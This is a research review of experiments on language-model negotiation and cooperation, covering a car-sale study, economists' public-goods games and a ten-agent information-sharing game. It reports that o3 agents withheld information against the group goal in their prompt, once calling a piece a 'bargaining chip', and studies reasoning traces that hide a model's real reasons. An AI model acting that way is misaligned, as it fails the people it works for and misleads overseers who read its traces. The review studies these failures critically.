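Swapping the reader's weights made almost no difference to how often it spotted the compatible issue (34.1% against 35.3%, last column of the table). This makes sense if the swap mainly changed how much the reader cared about each issue, since spotting a compatible issue depends on knowing which option the partner prefers. It also fits the finding that, in humans, fixed-sum and incompatibility errors are unrelated. So the self-centred reading that Li and colleagues demonstrate can explain missed trades between issues, but it does little to explain the missed compatible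 issue, which is their most striking result.

Rewording the partner's messages changed accuracy on the top priority by 5.3 points, and describing the partner as senior or junior didn't change it. Li and colleagues conclude that the reader isn't just generally suggestible. That is reasonable, but the treatments differ in strength. One replaces an entire payoff table, and in the matching case the new table contains the right answer, while the other only changes the tone.

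The reader's estimates of the partner's no-deal payoff were off by an average of 22.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the reader believed the partner was senior, its estimate rose by 1.10 points and its error by 1.09. The error grows in step with the estimate only if the estimate was already too high, so the reader must nearly always have overestimated. It would have put the payoff at about 53, when the true figure was 30. An agent with that belief would think its partner was close to walking away and might concede far more than it needed to.

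### Whose beliefs are these?

One model answered all 2,880 sets of questions, including those that addressed it as the negotiator, so for at least some agents the answers came from a different model than the one that had negotiated. The answers measure what a model can infer from the transcript, which may differ from what the agent believed when it made its offers.

This affects two of Li and colleagues' conclusions. They found no significant difference between the negotiator's and the analyst's answers, and inferred that taking part confers no advantage. But in both cases the reader hadn't taken part in the negotiation. Thompson (1995), in *They saw a negotiation*, found that role does matter in people. Neutral observers were more likely than the negotiators to detect compatible interests, and greater involvement made partisan observers less accurate.

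Li and colleagues also asked the reader to predict what its partner believed about the reader's interests. The prediction matched the partner's reported belief 72.5% of the time, although that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. They take this to mean that the agents track the conversation better than they track each other's interests. That may be right, but the same model made the prediction and reported the belief, so some of the matches may come from the model giving similar answers in both roles.

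The transcripts may also have lacked the answers. If a candidate never mentions remote work, no reader can tell how much it matters, and the failure comes from the exchange rather than the reader. Thompson, Peterson and Brodt (1996), in *Team negotiation*, found that when at least one side of a human negotiation was a team, the parties exchanged more information, judged each other's interests more accurately and made more joint profit. Li and colleagues' reader might have done nearly as well as the evidence allowed on some transcripts and badly on others. The effect of swapping the tables shows that the reader was imperfect, but it doesn't show how much a perfect reader would have found.

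### Would a better reading recover the value?

Within the experiment, more accurate answers about the partner went with only slightly smaller losses. Li and colleagues split the negotiations into two groups at the median accuracy of those answers. The more accurate group lost 20.0% of the joint value and the less accurate group 21.3%. The more accurate group also captured the compatible issue more often (26.7% against 18.8%), but the two groups together had only 154 deals, so this difference could be chance.

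Understanding the partner may still help, despite the weak correlation. The answers are a noisy measure of what the agents believed, which would hide part of any real effect, and even the more accurate group was far from perfect. Timing may also matter. Thompson and Hastie found that people who learned about the other side's interests early earned more than those who learned late. A second paper by Thompson and Hastie (1990) suggests that wrong beliefs at the start need not do much harm if the negotiator corrects them early, and it found differences between accurate and biased negotiators after only five minutes. Because the questions about the frozen transcripts cover the whole conversation, they can't distinguish an agent that understood its partner in turn two from one that worked it out as the deal closed. Cutting the transcripts off at different turns would show when each agent understood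 its partner.

Knowing what the partner wants may also not be enough. Thompson and Hrebec note that people sometimes accept an inferior outcome even when they realise their interests are compatible, and Cosentino and colleagues found that some language models understood their partner's priorities but got little in return for their concessions. In the shared-resource game, showing both agents all the projects recovered only a little over a quarter of the missing efficiency. That game is different, but the result suggests that better information would recover some of the loss here, though not most of it.

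A direct test would tell the agents about their partner's interests before they negotiate, much as Zhang and colleagues reveal a scripted opponent's hidden traits. One group would learn only which issue is compatible, another would learn the partner's full ranking, and a third would learn nothing new. If the first group still missed the compatible issue, poor knowledge of the partner could not be the reason. Every agent should also calculate what a few packages are worth to it, so researchers can exclude agents that misread their own payoff tables.

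Stronger models probably lose less. GPT-5.2, itself now old, already lost much less in the job negotiation run by Zhu and colleagues. The weakness in reading a partner may outlast the large losses. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* tested language models in a game that depends on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and want. It found that the most advanced reasoning models at the time did significantly worse than older models on some theory-of-mind tasks. Better general reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee a better reading of the partner, and a newer model needs its own test against the random acceptable package.

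## A ten-term car sale: knowing what the other side wants and failing to trade on it

If negotiators lose value because they misread each other's priorities, they should do better when told what those priorities are. In May 2026, Cosentino and colleagues tested this with a simulated car sale.

### Who gains from the information?

The buyer and seller have to agree on price, delivery date, down payment, trade-in allowance, model, colour, interior, warranty, service and accessories. Each side's payoff is a weighted sum over these terms, with private weights drawn at random for each negotiation. The researchers rescale each payoff so that no deal scores 0 and the side's ideal contract scores 1. They set the no-deal payoff at the value of the worst contract a side may sign, so practically any deal beats walking away.

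An informed agent gets a list that sorts the other side's wishes into critical, important and flexible. It also gets advice on using the list, such as never to give the partner something it wants for free. The researchers ran 100 negotiations for each of four conditions, with Qwen3-235B on both sides, and then repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. Both models date from 2025 and are old by December 2026. These are the Qwen results:

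| Who has the list | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff | Joint total | Talks without a deal | Joint total with failed talks as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% | 0.954 |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% | 0.973 |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% | 0.874 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% | 0.987 |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The seller's loss could be chance, since each of the two averages has a standard error of almost 0.02. The buyer's gain is too large to be chance, and it was nearly the same with DeepSeek-R1 (0.070), where the seller lost only 0.016. The safest conclusion is that giving the seller the list helped the buyer but not the seller.

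The payoffs and the first joint total cover only completed deals. The seller-only condition is worst in the last column, which counts failed talks as zero. But the failure rate is very noisy. In a second experiment, talks in the same set-up with no lists failed 5% of the time instead of 13%, and DeepSeek-R1's failure rate didn't rise when only the seller was informed.

A seller can get a smaller share without reducing the total surplus. A concession reduces that total only when the giver loses more than the receiver gains. If the seller of machine parts accepts payment at the middle date instead of early, it loses 25 points and the buyer gains 10, so the total falls by 15. In the car sale, the total in completed deals rose slightly when only the seller was informed, so its concessions mostly moved value to the buyer.

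### Measuring a concession and its return

To see whether agents were trading or just giving things away, Cosentino and colleagues compared each offer with the same agent's previous one. A language model read the agent's reasoning trace and listed what the agent thought its partner wanted. For each term $f$ on that list, $d_f$ is +1 if the agent thinks the partner wants a higher value and −1 if it thinks the partner wants a lower one. $\Delta_f$ is the change in the agent's offer, as a share of the range open to it. The concession measure adds up the moves in the partner's favour:

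$$c = \sum_f \max(0,\ d_f\,\Delta_f).$$

The own-gain measure looks at the $K$ terms with the largest weights $\theta_k$ in the agent's own payoff and averages the moves in the agent's favour:

$$g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \operatorname{sign}(\theta_k)\,\Delta_k.$$

If an agent trades well, $g$ should be positive when $c$ is positive.

Suppose a seller's two largest weights are 0.50 for price and 0.10 for the down payment, and $K$ is 2. The seller wants both to be high and correctly believes the buyer wants both to be low. Its price range is $30,000 wide, so $3,000 is a tenth of that range. Its down payment range is 15% to 40%, so 5 percentage points is a fifth of that range.

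| Change in the seller's offer | $c$ | $g$ | Change in the seller's weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price down $3,000 | 0.1 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Price down $3,000, down payment up 10 points | 0.1 | +0.15 | −0.01 |
| Price up $3,000, down payment down 5 points | 0.2 | −0.05 | +0.03 |

The first move is a gift, and the measures correctly show it as a concession with no return. But $g$ ignores the size of the weights, so the second move looks like a good trade, although it leaves the seller slightly worse off, and the third looks like a gift, although it is the only one that benefits the seller. The measure also misses a return that comes one offer later, so a seller that concedes now and gains in the next round appears to have got nothing.

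With Qwen, own gain on concession turns was typically near zero or negative. It was lowest for the seller when only the seller had the list, and for the buyer when only the buyer had it. DeepSeek sellers also had negative own gain when they conceded, in all four conditions. DeepSeek buyers did a little better, with a small positive own gain when only the seller had the list.

The final contracts are better evidence because they don't depend on $g$ or on anyone's reading of the traces. When the two sides preferred different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who conceded on the model or interior could have asked for a higher price in return, but the average price was within $1,000 of the average when the buyer conceded.

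### The first price named

In the 123 sedan sales that Cosentino and colleagues examined, the first price anyone proposed strongly predicted the final price, while how much either side cared about price hardly mattered. A price that doesn't reflect these priorities can reduce joint value as well as shift it between the two sides, because a good deal would set a high price when the seller cares more about price than the buyer does, and a low one when the buyer cares more.

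The researchers didn't vary the opening price, so this is only a correlation. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) told some sellers to start above their target price. They scored buyers on a scale where 1 is the buyer's target price and 0 is the highest price it should accept. GPT-4o buyers' score fell from −0.04 to −0.41 when sellers used this tactic, and warning the buyers about it raised the score only to −0.35. The other three models in the main comparison, also from 2024, showed the same pattern. The reasoning models o1 and QwQ were less susceptible, so the effect may be weaker in newer models, although Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 also reason before they answer.

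### A template for trading

In their second experiment, Cosentino and colleagues made some agents fill in a plan before every offer, naming one thing to concede, one thing to demand for it, and a package combining the two. This should have helped if the agents simply hadn't thought of asking for something in return.

| Qwen3-235B | Distance from the Pareto frontier | Talks without a deal |
|---|---|---|
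| No lists, no template | 0.084 | 5% |
| No lists, template | 0.095 | 5% |
| Both have lists, no template | 0.053 | 13% |
| Both have lists, template | 0.058 | 20% |

The lists brought deals clearly closer to the frontier, so the agents made some use of them. The template had no measurable effect on the distance to the frontier. It may have caused a few more breakdowns, but with 100 negotiations per row, the increase from 13% to 20% could be chance. DeepSeek-R1 showed no clear gain from the template either.

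One exchange suggests why. A buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller then planned to add accessories and demand that the allowance go back to $5,000. Either package might have been reasonable, but the seller's didn't respond to the buyer's offer. This looks like an interaction failure, which a template that each agent fills in alone is unlikely to fix.

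### Accommodation, miscalculation or silence?

Neither hard bargaining nor ignorance of the buyer's wishes explains why a seller would give up the model it wants without getting a better price in return. By the middle of the talks, informed buyers scored above 0.7 on a measure of whether they had correctly named the seller's five most important wishes, and informed sellers reached that level more slowly. The agents could copy the answers from their prompts, so the score mainly shows that they had read them. The problem was different in the five-issue deals, where a model often couldn't tell what its partner wanted.

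Among informed pairs without the template, failed talks lowered the joint payoff by an average of about 0.15 per negotiation. Moving every completed deal to the nearest point on the frontier would have raised it by less than 0.07. Cosentino and colleagues don't analyse why talks failed, so the part of the loss they explain best may be the smaller part. Some of those talks may have been stand-offs, since Qwen buyers tended to hold back what they thought the seller wanted. In others, the agents may have kept proposing terms that broke limits they couldn't see.

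It's also unclear whether the agents knew how much they lost with each concession. Cosentino and colleagues never asked them what a contract was worth, and the prompts would have made that hard to answer. The prompts sort an agent's own preferences into the same three tiers, with no numbers. "Important" covers weights from 0.3 to 0.6, so one important term can matter nearly twice as much as another. The prompts have a slot for "utility info, if any", but no example of what went into it. The template also calls for a concession that loses the agent little, without giving it a way to work out how much it would lose.

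An agent in this position could easily accept a bad rate of exchange. Asking for nothing at all is harder to explain, because recognising that mistake takes no arithmetic. If sellers had a calculator like the one proposed for the campsite task and still gave things away, accommodation would be the better explanation.

The format of the offers may have contributed too. An agent states only the terms it wants to change, and the software copies the rest from the partner's last offer. A seller that replies with a higher price and nothing else has therefore accepted the buyer's model, interior and warranty. Some of these concessions may have been oversights. Requiring agents to state all ten terms in every offer would be an easy way to test this.

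Every agent was also told in its prompt that making a deal was important and that it shouldn't let the perfect be the enemy of the good. Agents that follow this advice will concede more, but buyers and sellers got the same advice, so it doesn't explain why Qwen sellers accommodated and Qwen buyers didn't.

Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that training on human feedback is a deeper cause, because it makes models agreeable and so inclined to concede early. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) also cites training that rewards agreeableness as a cause. Neither paper tests the idea, but other experiments do show over-accommodation. Zhang and colleagues found that warm signals from a scripted opponent led agents to concede too much. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.008 as a buyer on a measure of how firmly negotiators hold their position, while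 humans scored between 0.64 and 0.72.

Models can also fail to act on what they know when there is nobody to accommodate. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had three open models play simple two-choice games against an opponent with fixed habits. They trained a simple program to read each model's estimate of those habits from its internal activity. Choosing the best reply to that estimate would have scored higher than the model's own play in about 95% of games. One trivial reason was that the models favoured whichever option was labelled A. The models also had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't compare the options in writing first. With GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between the best reply and the model's own play largely closed in games with two choices but reopened with three.

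An agent that fails to use what it knows can even become too stubborn. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) studied a game with several parties and one saboteur. It found that most failed talks were near misses, in which one hard bargainer voted with the saboteur against a deal that was good for every honest party. The hard bargainer had usually spotted the saboteur, but it noticed in only 0.8% of cases that, with the saboteur voting no, its own vote would decide the outcome.

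### Can a trace reveal a motive?

The payoffs and contracts in the car sale can be established without the traces, but the traces matter for the explanation that sellers understood what the buyer wanted and gave way without using that knowledge to their advantage. A model could, however, choose an offer first and then write a justification. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) counts such reasoning as unfaithful even if every step is correct, because the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

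What a model writes in its trace can change what it does. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a sentence into the trace that gave an absurd reason for leaving out an obvious candidate such as Einstein. The expected names appeared more than 99% of the time without the inserted sentence, but with it they appeared 26% of the time for DeepSeek-R1 and 8% for Qwen3-235B, the two models in the car sale. When the researchers asked why the name was missing, DeepSeek-R1 gave the real reason in 5% of cases and Qwen in 18%. Asking a seller after the talks why it gave way would therefore be a poor substitute for reading its trace.

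But a planted sentence shows only that a trace can change a decision, and sentences that a model writes unprompted may do less. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tracked when DeepSeek-R1's final answer became readable from its internal activity. On easy questions of fact, the answer was readable there long before it appeared in the trace, so much of the reasoning was for show. On hard science questions, the answer developed in the internal activity and the trace together. A decision about ten contract terms might resemble either case. The trace may also omit the main influence on a decision. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that when a cue in the prompt swayed DeepSeek-R1's answer, the model described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. A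 seller swayed by the advice to reach a deal might still never mention it.

The model that reads the traces adds its own errors. Cosentino and colleagues report no check of its lists against human readers, and such readings can depend heavily on the method. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 traces to measure how often models acknowledged a hint that had changed their answer, and got rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. For hints that appealed to someone's opinion, two of the methods differed by 43 points, mainly because one counted any mention of the hint while the other checked whether the answer rested on it. The concession measure has the same problem, since it counts a wish as soon as the trace mentions it.

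It is even harder to tell from the text which sentences mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen models solve maths problems and restarted them many times from each step to see which steps changed the chance of reaching the final answer. Two steps in one solution began by raising the possibility of an error, but only one changed the chance, from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read the solutions were poor at identifying the steps that mattered.

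The best evidence that the sellers' knowledge affected their offers is that the buyer's payoff rose in both models from the first condition to the third, when the only planned difference was the seller's list. This doesn't explain why the sellers gave way. Researchers could use restarting here too, by deleting what a seller wrote about the buyer's wishes and having it produce the offer again many times. If the concession kept appearing, those sentences probably weren't the cause.

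A poker experiment suggests a way to separate accommodation from miscalculation. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, made agents write four labelled lines before each move: their chance of winning, the chance they needed to justify staying in, the rule for comparing the two, and their decision. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 38% of the errors that Wang could classify came from a bad estimate of the chance of winning. In another 33%, the estimates were sound but the decision broke the rule the agent had just written, nearly always by being too cautious. The rest were close calls. Telling the agent to apply the rule mechanically halved the number of times it broke the rule. DeepSeek's reasoning model rarely broke the rule and mostly erred in its estimates.

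The labels also made the traces easier to read. When Wang used a simple program to extract Haiku's decision from its free text, the decision seemed to contradict the move 26% of the time, compared with 0.7% when the decision was on a labelled line. A car seller could use similar labels to record what it would lose by a concession, what it would gain in return, and whether it will make the offer. Wrong figures would indicate a comprehension error, while a losing trade made with the right figures would indicate that the seller was accommodating the buyer.

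## Free information sharing: automating one side to separate inability from unwillingness

Labelled traces still rely on an agent to report its own reasons. Another approach is to change the task so that one explanation no longer applies, then measure how much the behaviour changes. Economists used this approach to study why people give away money they could keep, a puzzle that mirrors failed bargaining.

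### Kindness or confusion

Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, put students in groups of five and gave each student 60 tokens per round. Each token a student kept earned them one cent, while each token put into a common fund earned every group member half a cent. Each student therefore earned most by contributing nothing, but if all five contributed everything, each got $1.50 instead of the 60 cents they would get if nobody contributed. Most students contributed something. They may have been kind, or they may not have realised that keeping the tokens paid better.

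To separate the two, Andreoni ran three versions of the game for ten rounds, with 40 students in each.

| Version | Students contributing in an average round |
|---|---|
| Students keep what they earn | 72% |
| The same, but students also see how their earnings rank in the group | 57% |
| Students see their rank, and their pay depends only on it | 26% |

In the last version, the top earner in each group got 95 cents and the bottom earner 65. Cooperation could not make everyone richer because the group's total pay was fixed, so Andreoni attributed the remaining contributions to confusion. He attributed the drop from 57% to 26% to kindness. The drop from 72% to 57% could be due to kindness or confusion, because seeing the ranks may clear up confusion or make students more competitive. Averaged over the rounds, kindness accounted for 43% of the cooperation, confusion for 33%, and the ambiguous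 part for 23%.

In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, Houser and Kurzban (2002) removed the people who could benefit from kindness by having 32 students each play in a group with three computer programs. Another 20 students played with each other in groups of four. The students with computer partners knew that the programs' contributions were fixed in advance, but they still contributed 28.6% of their tokens, compared with 52.8% in the human groups. Houser and Kurzban divided the first figure by the second and attributed 54% of the cooperation to confusion.

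This calculation assumes that computer partners remove kindness and that they leave confusion unchanged. Houser and Kurzban mention reasons to doubt both assumptions. Students saw the programs' contributions before choosing their own, which may have made the incentives clearer than in the human groups. Some students may also have contributed to avoid looking greedy or to save the experimenters money.

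Economists still disagree about how much confusion there is in public-goods games. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West found in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (2016) that people cooperated in the same patterns with computers as with humans, which suggests widespread confusion. After giving people more training, Wang, Li and colleagues found in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games* (2024) that participants contributed more to humans than to computers. The researchers suggest that people contribute to computers mainly because of social norms, in which case a computer partner doesn't remove every social motive.

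Their participants had to answer a quiz correctly before they could play. On a further question about how much to contribute to earn the most, at most 4% showed a misunderstanding. But Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that in one of the two experiments 74% got a related question wrong, about whether the most profitable contribution depends on what the others contribute (it doesn't). Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that measured confusion changes when the same game is framed as taking from the fund instead of giving to it. A negotiator that passes one comprehension check may therefore still misunderstand something important.

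Andreoni also noticed that mistakes in his game look like kindness, because the selfish choice is to contribute zero and a mistake can only raise the contribution. In negotiation, mistakes may look like stubbornness when evaluators compare the outcome with the best possible deal, since a mistake can only lower that score.

### Ten agents with nothing to lose by helping

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) applied this kind of separation to language models. Ten copies of a model work for the same company for 20 rounds. There are 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and each agent starts with its own ten. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four particular pieces. A public directory shows who holds what. On its turn, an agent can ask for pieces, send pieces to others and submit finished tasks any number of times.

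Messages are free, and an agent that sends a piece keeps a copy. The agent that submits a task earns $10,000. If agent $i$ earns $R_i$, the group earns

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{10} R_i,$$

and the prompt tells every agent to maximise $W$. Sending a piece does nothing for the sender's own $R_i$, but it helps somebody else finish a task. In the mazes and scheduling problems used to measure collaboration losses, agents succeeded or failed together. Here only the instruction gives them a common goal.

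A simple program that asks for everything it needs, answers every request and submits at once completes 204 tasks, which is the ceiling in the table below. Each agent can finish two tasks every two rounds, because it asks in one round and submits in the next.

Yadav and colleagues then automated one side of the exchange at a time. With automatic requests, which are meant to test willingness, the software asks every holder for every missing piece, and the agents decide whether to answer. With automatic fulfilment, which is meant to test competence, the software truthfully answers every request, and the agents only have to ask and submit.

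| Model | No automation | Automatic requests | Automatic fulfilment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

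All eight models date from 2025 and are old by December 2026. Each figure is an average of five runs.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's output nearly tripled when software made its requests but didn't improve when software answered requests for it, so its main problem was failing to ask for what it needed. Automating requests didn't help OpenAI's o3, but automating answers brought its output close to the ceiling. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini understood the task but withheld information.

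They also conclude that capability doesn't predict cooperation, because the models' scores on a general ranking correlated at only 0.16 with the number of tasks completed. With only eight models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The number of tasks completed also depends on both competence and cooperation, which is why the researchers needed the automated conditions.

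### "Bargaining chips" in a game without bargaining

The agents wrote private thoughts every round. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these for phrases about withholding information, using it as leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. They found such language in 39.3% of o3's thoughts, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's, 0.1% of o3-mini's, and none of Claude Sonnet 4's or Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In one thought, o3 called a piece of information a great bargaining chip.

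This supports unwillingness for o3, even allowing for the general doubts about reasoning traces. The search is imperfect, though, because it counts the word "leverage" in any sense, including an agent's plan to leverage the directory. For o3-mini, the traces suggest that agents were not deliberately withholding information. They almost never wrote about holding anything back, even though o3-mini completed an average of only 27.2 tasks in the searched runs, compared with 102.8 in the main experiment.

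One of the thoughts quoted as evidence of strategy may show a comprehension error. An o3 agent wrote, "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." But it would have kept the information even after sending it. The prompt tells agents to "transfer" information, which might suggest that the sender loses it. An agent with this belief would hesitate to share even if it wanted to maximise group revenue. Asking the agent whether it still has a piece of information after sending it would expose the mistake.

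The agents may also have had a reason to trade information rather than give it away. Yadav and colleagues treat sharing as neutral for a selfish agent because it never directly changes the sender's revenue. But if other agents answer only those who offer something in return, an agent that gives everything away has nothing left to offer. In a sample prompt from the middle of a game, agents are already proposing swaps, and a board shows what each has earned in dollars. All ten agents are copies of one model, so a slight tendency to trade could quickly become the group's norm.

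### Paying agents to share

If an agent withholds information because it gains nothing by sharing, a bonus for sharing should help. Clearer instructions should help more if the agent fails to work out what to do. Yadav and colleagues tried both. In one condition, an agent got $1,000 for each piece of information it sent truthfully. In another, the prompt told agents to ask for everything they needed, send what others asked for, and submit tasks as soon as possible.

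A third condition hid the revenue board, public system messages and the agents' own earlier thoughts, in case comparisons had made the agents competitive. The table shows the number of tasks completed and the change from the main experiment.

| Model | Main experiment | Clearer instructions | Sharing bonus | Less information shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 164.8 (+2.4%) | 162.8 (+1.1%) | 161.8 (+0.5%) |
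| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 139.8 (+5.9%) | 125.8 (−4.7%) | 112.2 (−15.0%) |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 128.8 (+25.3%) | 123.0 (+19.6%) | 133.0 (+29.4%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 166.4 (+78.0%) | 137.3 (+46.8%) | 118.0 (+26.2%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 156.8 (+99.3%) | 137.3 (+74.5%) | 117.1 (+48.8%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 75.0 (+20.6%) | 68.2 (+9.6%) | 64.4 (+3.5%) |
| o3 | 34.4 | 62.8 (+82.6%) | 100.0 (+190.7%) | 42.0 (+22.1%) |
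| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 19.4 (+64.4%) | 14.2 (+20.3%) | 25.2 (+113.6%) |

Only o3 responded much more strongly to the bonus than to the instructions. GPT-5-mini, which had been classed as unwilling based on the automated conditions, gained more from the instructions. Yadav and colleagues here describe GPT-5-mini as limited by competence, although they had earlier attributed its failures to poor cooperation.

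Neither change isolates one cause. The instructions to send what others ask for may persuade an agent that had chosen to withhold. The bonus draws attention to sending, so it may help an agent that had overlooked requests. Hiding information also shortens the prompt, and a shorter history alone stopped Llama 2 from drifting back to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

A task needs four pieces, so the bonuses for one task can reach 40% of its value, although Yadav and colleagues call the bonus tiny because each one is 10% of that value. An agent could also earn $90,000 by sending all ten of its starting pieces to each of the nine other agents, whether or not they had asked. By comparison, o3 agents in the main experiment earned an average of about $34,400 each in a whole game.

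An agent that cared only about its own income would have answered every request to collect the bonus. But o3 answered only 68.6% of requests with the bonus, up from 60.1% without it. Self-interest can't explain the requests it still left unanswered. The model might have missed them, misunderstood the bonus, or followed a habit of trading that the payment didn't change.

### What else the automation changed

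With automatic requests, o3-mini's agents reached only 17.2% of the ceiling, but that figure can't measure how willing they were to share information in the original game. There, they had to ask as well as answer, and they reached 50.4%, so they must have been willing to share enough to get that far. Automating the requests meant that no agent could miss out on help by failing to ask. If the agents' willingness and competence had stayed the same, their output should have risen or stayed where it was instead of falling.

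Part of the drop came from tasks that agents could have submitted but didn't. o3-mini submitted 95.4% of the tasks for which it held all four pieces without automation, but 60.7% with automatic requests. Withholding can't explain this, because those agents already had everything they needed. Yadav and colleagues nevertheless attribute the whole shortfall in this condition to agents withholding, delaying or altering information.

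GPT-5-mini's output also fell by about half, from 38.6% to 18.6%, even though the share of requests it answered rose from 45.4% to 65.0%. This suggests that something other than willingness to help got worse. The response rates are uncertain, since the paper gives o3-mini's rate in the main experiment as 94.6% in one table and 70.5% in another, but they need only be roughly right to support this inference.

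One possibility is overload, because the software repeats its requests every round and an agent must sort through a long list before it gets to its own tasks. Automatic fulfilment removes both this work and the opportunity to withhold information. With it, o3 submitted all the tasks it could have finished, compared with 44.6% without it. This shows that o3 could complete its own tasks when requests were handled for it, but not that it could have handled both and chose not to.

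Doubling the number of agents to 20 made little difference to the share of tasks completed, which fell from 80.5% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 51.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini. Yadav and colleagues report larger drops, from 99.8% to 73.2% and from 95.4% to 46.8%, which seem to support the overload explanation. But the first figure in each of their pairs is the share of finishable tasks that were submitted, while the second is the number of completed tasks divided by 400.

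Comparing games of different lengths gives better evidence. GPT-5-mini completed 65.8 tasks in 10 rounds but only 78.7 in 20, so it worked much more slowly in the longer games. Long message histories may have confused it, or relations between the agents may have worsened. A fixed unwillingness to share would have slowed it from the start. However, results vary a lot between runs, and DeepSeek-R1 also slowed down in 20-round games but not in 30-round ones.

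Even when agents usually help, occasional lapses can greatly reduce output in this game, whatever their cause. If agents answer each request 76.5% of the time, o3-mini's response rate with automatic requests, all four pieces for a task arrive in the same round only 34% of the time ($0.765^4 \approx 0.34$). Agents can ask again, but they lose a round each time.

Researchers could separate overload from unwillingness by adding a single command that truthfully answers every waiting request. The agent would still decide whether to help, but helping would take almost no work. If o3-mini used the command and its output recovered, the workload would have been its problem. If o3 ignored the command, that would be much stronger evidence that it was withholding information on purpose.

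Researchers could also measure each step of information sharing separately. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), agents share ratings of several options and then privately calculate a total for each one. A wrong total shows that an agent received the ratings but didn't use them correctly. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), an agent has to pay to obtain information for somebody else. This is closer to bargaining, where a selfish agent can have good reasons not to help. The paper records separately whether agents obtain the information, pass it on and use it.

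### When withholding pays

An agent that withholds information in Yadav and colleagues' game is failing at the goal in its prompt, whereas a negotiator that does so may be serving its client well. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), agents bargained with a scripted counterpart, and the researchers inserted one sentence that disclosed private information. The sentence lowered the agent's surplus by 0.30 to 0.32 on a normalised scale in talks that reached agreement both with and without it and in which the agent hadn't disclosed the information anyway. Across all the talks, the share ending in a deal fell by 11 to 18 percentage points.

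Disclosure can also help, since two negotiators can't find good trades if neither says what it wants. Erdogan and colleagues found that full information could make agreement more likely but the division of the gains less equal. An agent that alone had exact information could still end up with less than its uninformed partner when it moved second. Refusing to answer a question is therefore weak evidence of incompetence or greed.

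The automation itself carries over to the buyer and seller of machine parts, where the equivalent of automatic fulfilment is a scripted seller that accepts any package worth at least 30 points to it. If the buyer knows this rule, can see the seller's table and reads its own table correctly, it should propose the low price, fast delivery, the middle payment date and North, which earns it 90 points. Even a stubborn buyer should propose this package, because the scripted seller doesn't bargain.

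The buyer that read its delivery row in reverse would propose the low price, slow delivery, late payment and North, expecting 100 points but getting 50. The loss of 40 points can't come from a stand-off, so this version tests competence.

To test willingness, the program could make the offers and let the buyer accept or refuse them. Suppose it offers the package worth 70 points to each side. While the talks can continue, the buyer may refuse because it hopes for 80 or because it misreads the package as worth 20. If the program makes the same offer final, a buyer that was holding out for 80 should accept, since 70 is more than the 30 it gets without a deal. A buyer that misreads its table should still refuse, since it takes the package to be worth less than 30.

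A bonus could serve the same purpose, but its size matters. Suppose the buyer gets $b$ extra points for signing now, and thinks that the seller will otherwise grant the low price with probability $p$. Holding out is worthwhile only if

$$80p + 30(1-p) > 70 + b, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{40+b}{50}.$$

With a bonus of 9 points, the buyer would have to be more than 98% sure that the seller would give in. The buyer with the reversed row would value the offer at $20 + 9 = 29$ points and still refuse. With a bonus of 11, it would value the offer at 31 points and sign too, so its choice would no longer distinguish it from the other buyer.

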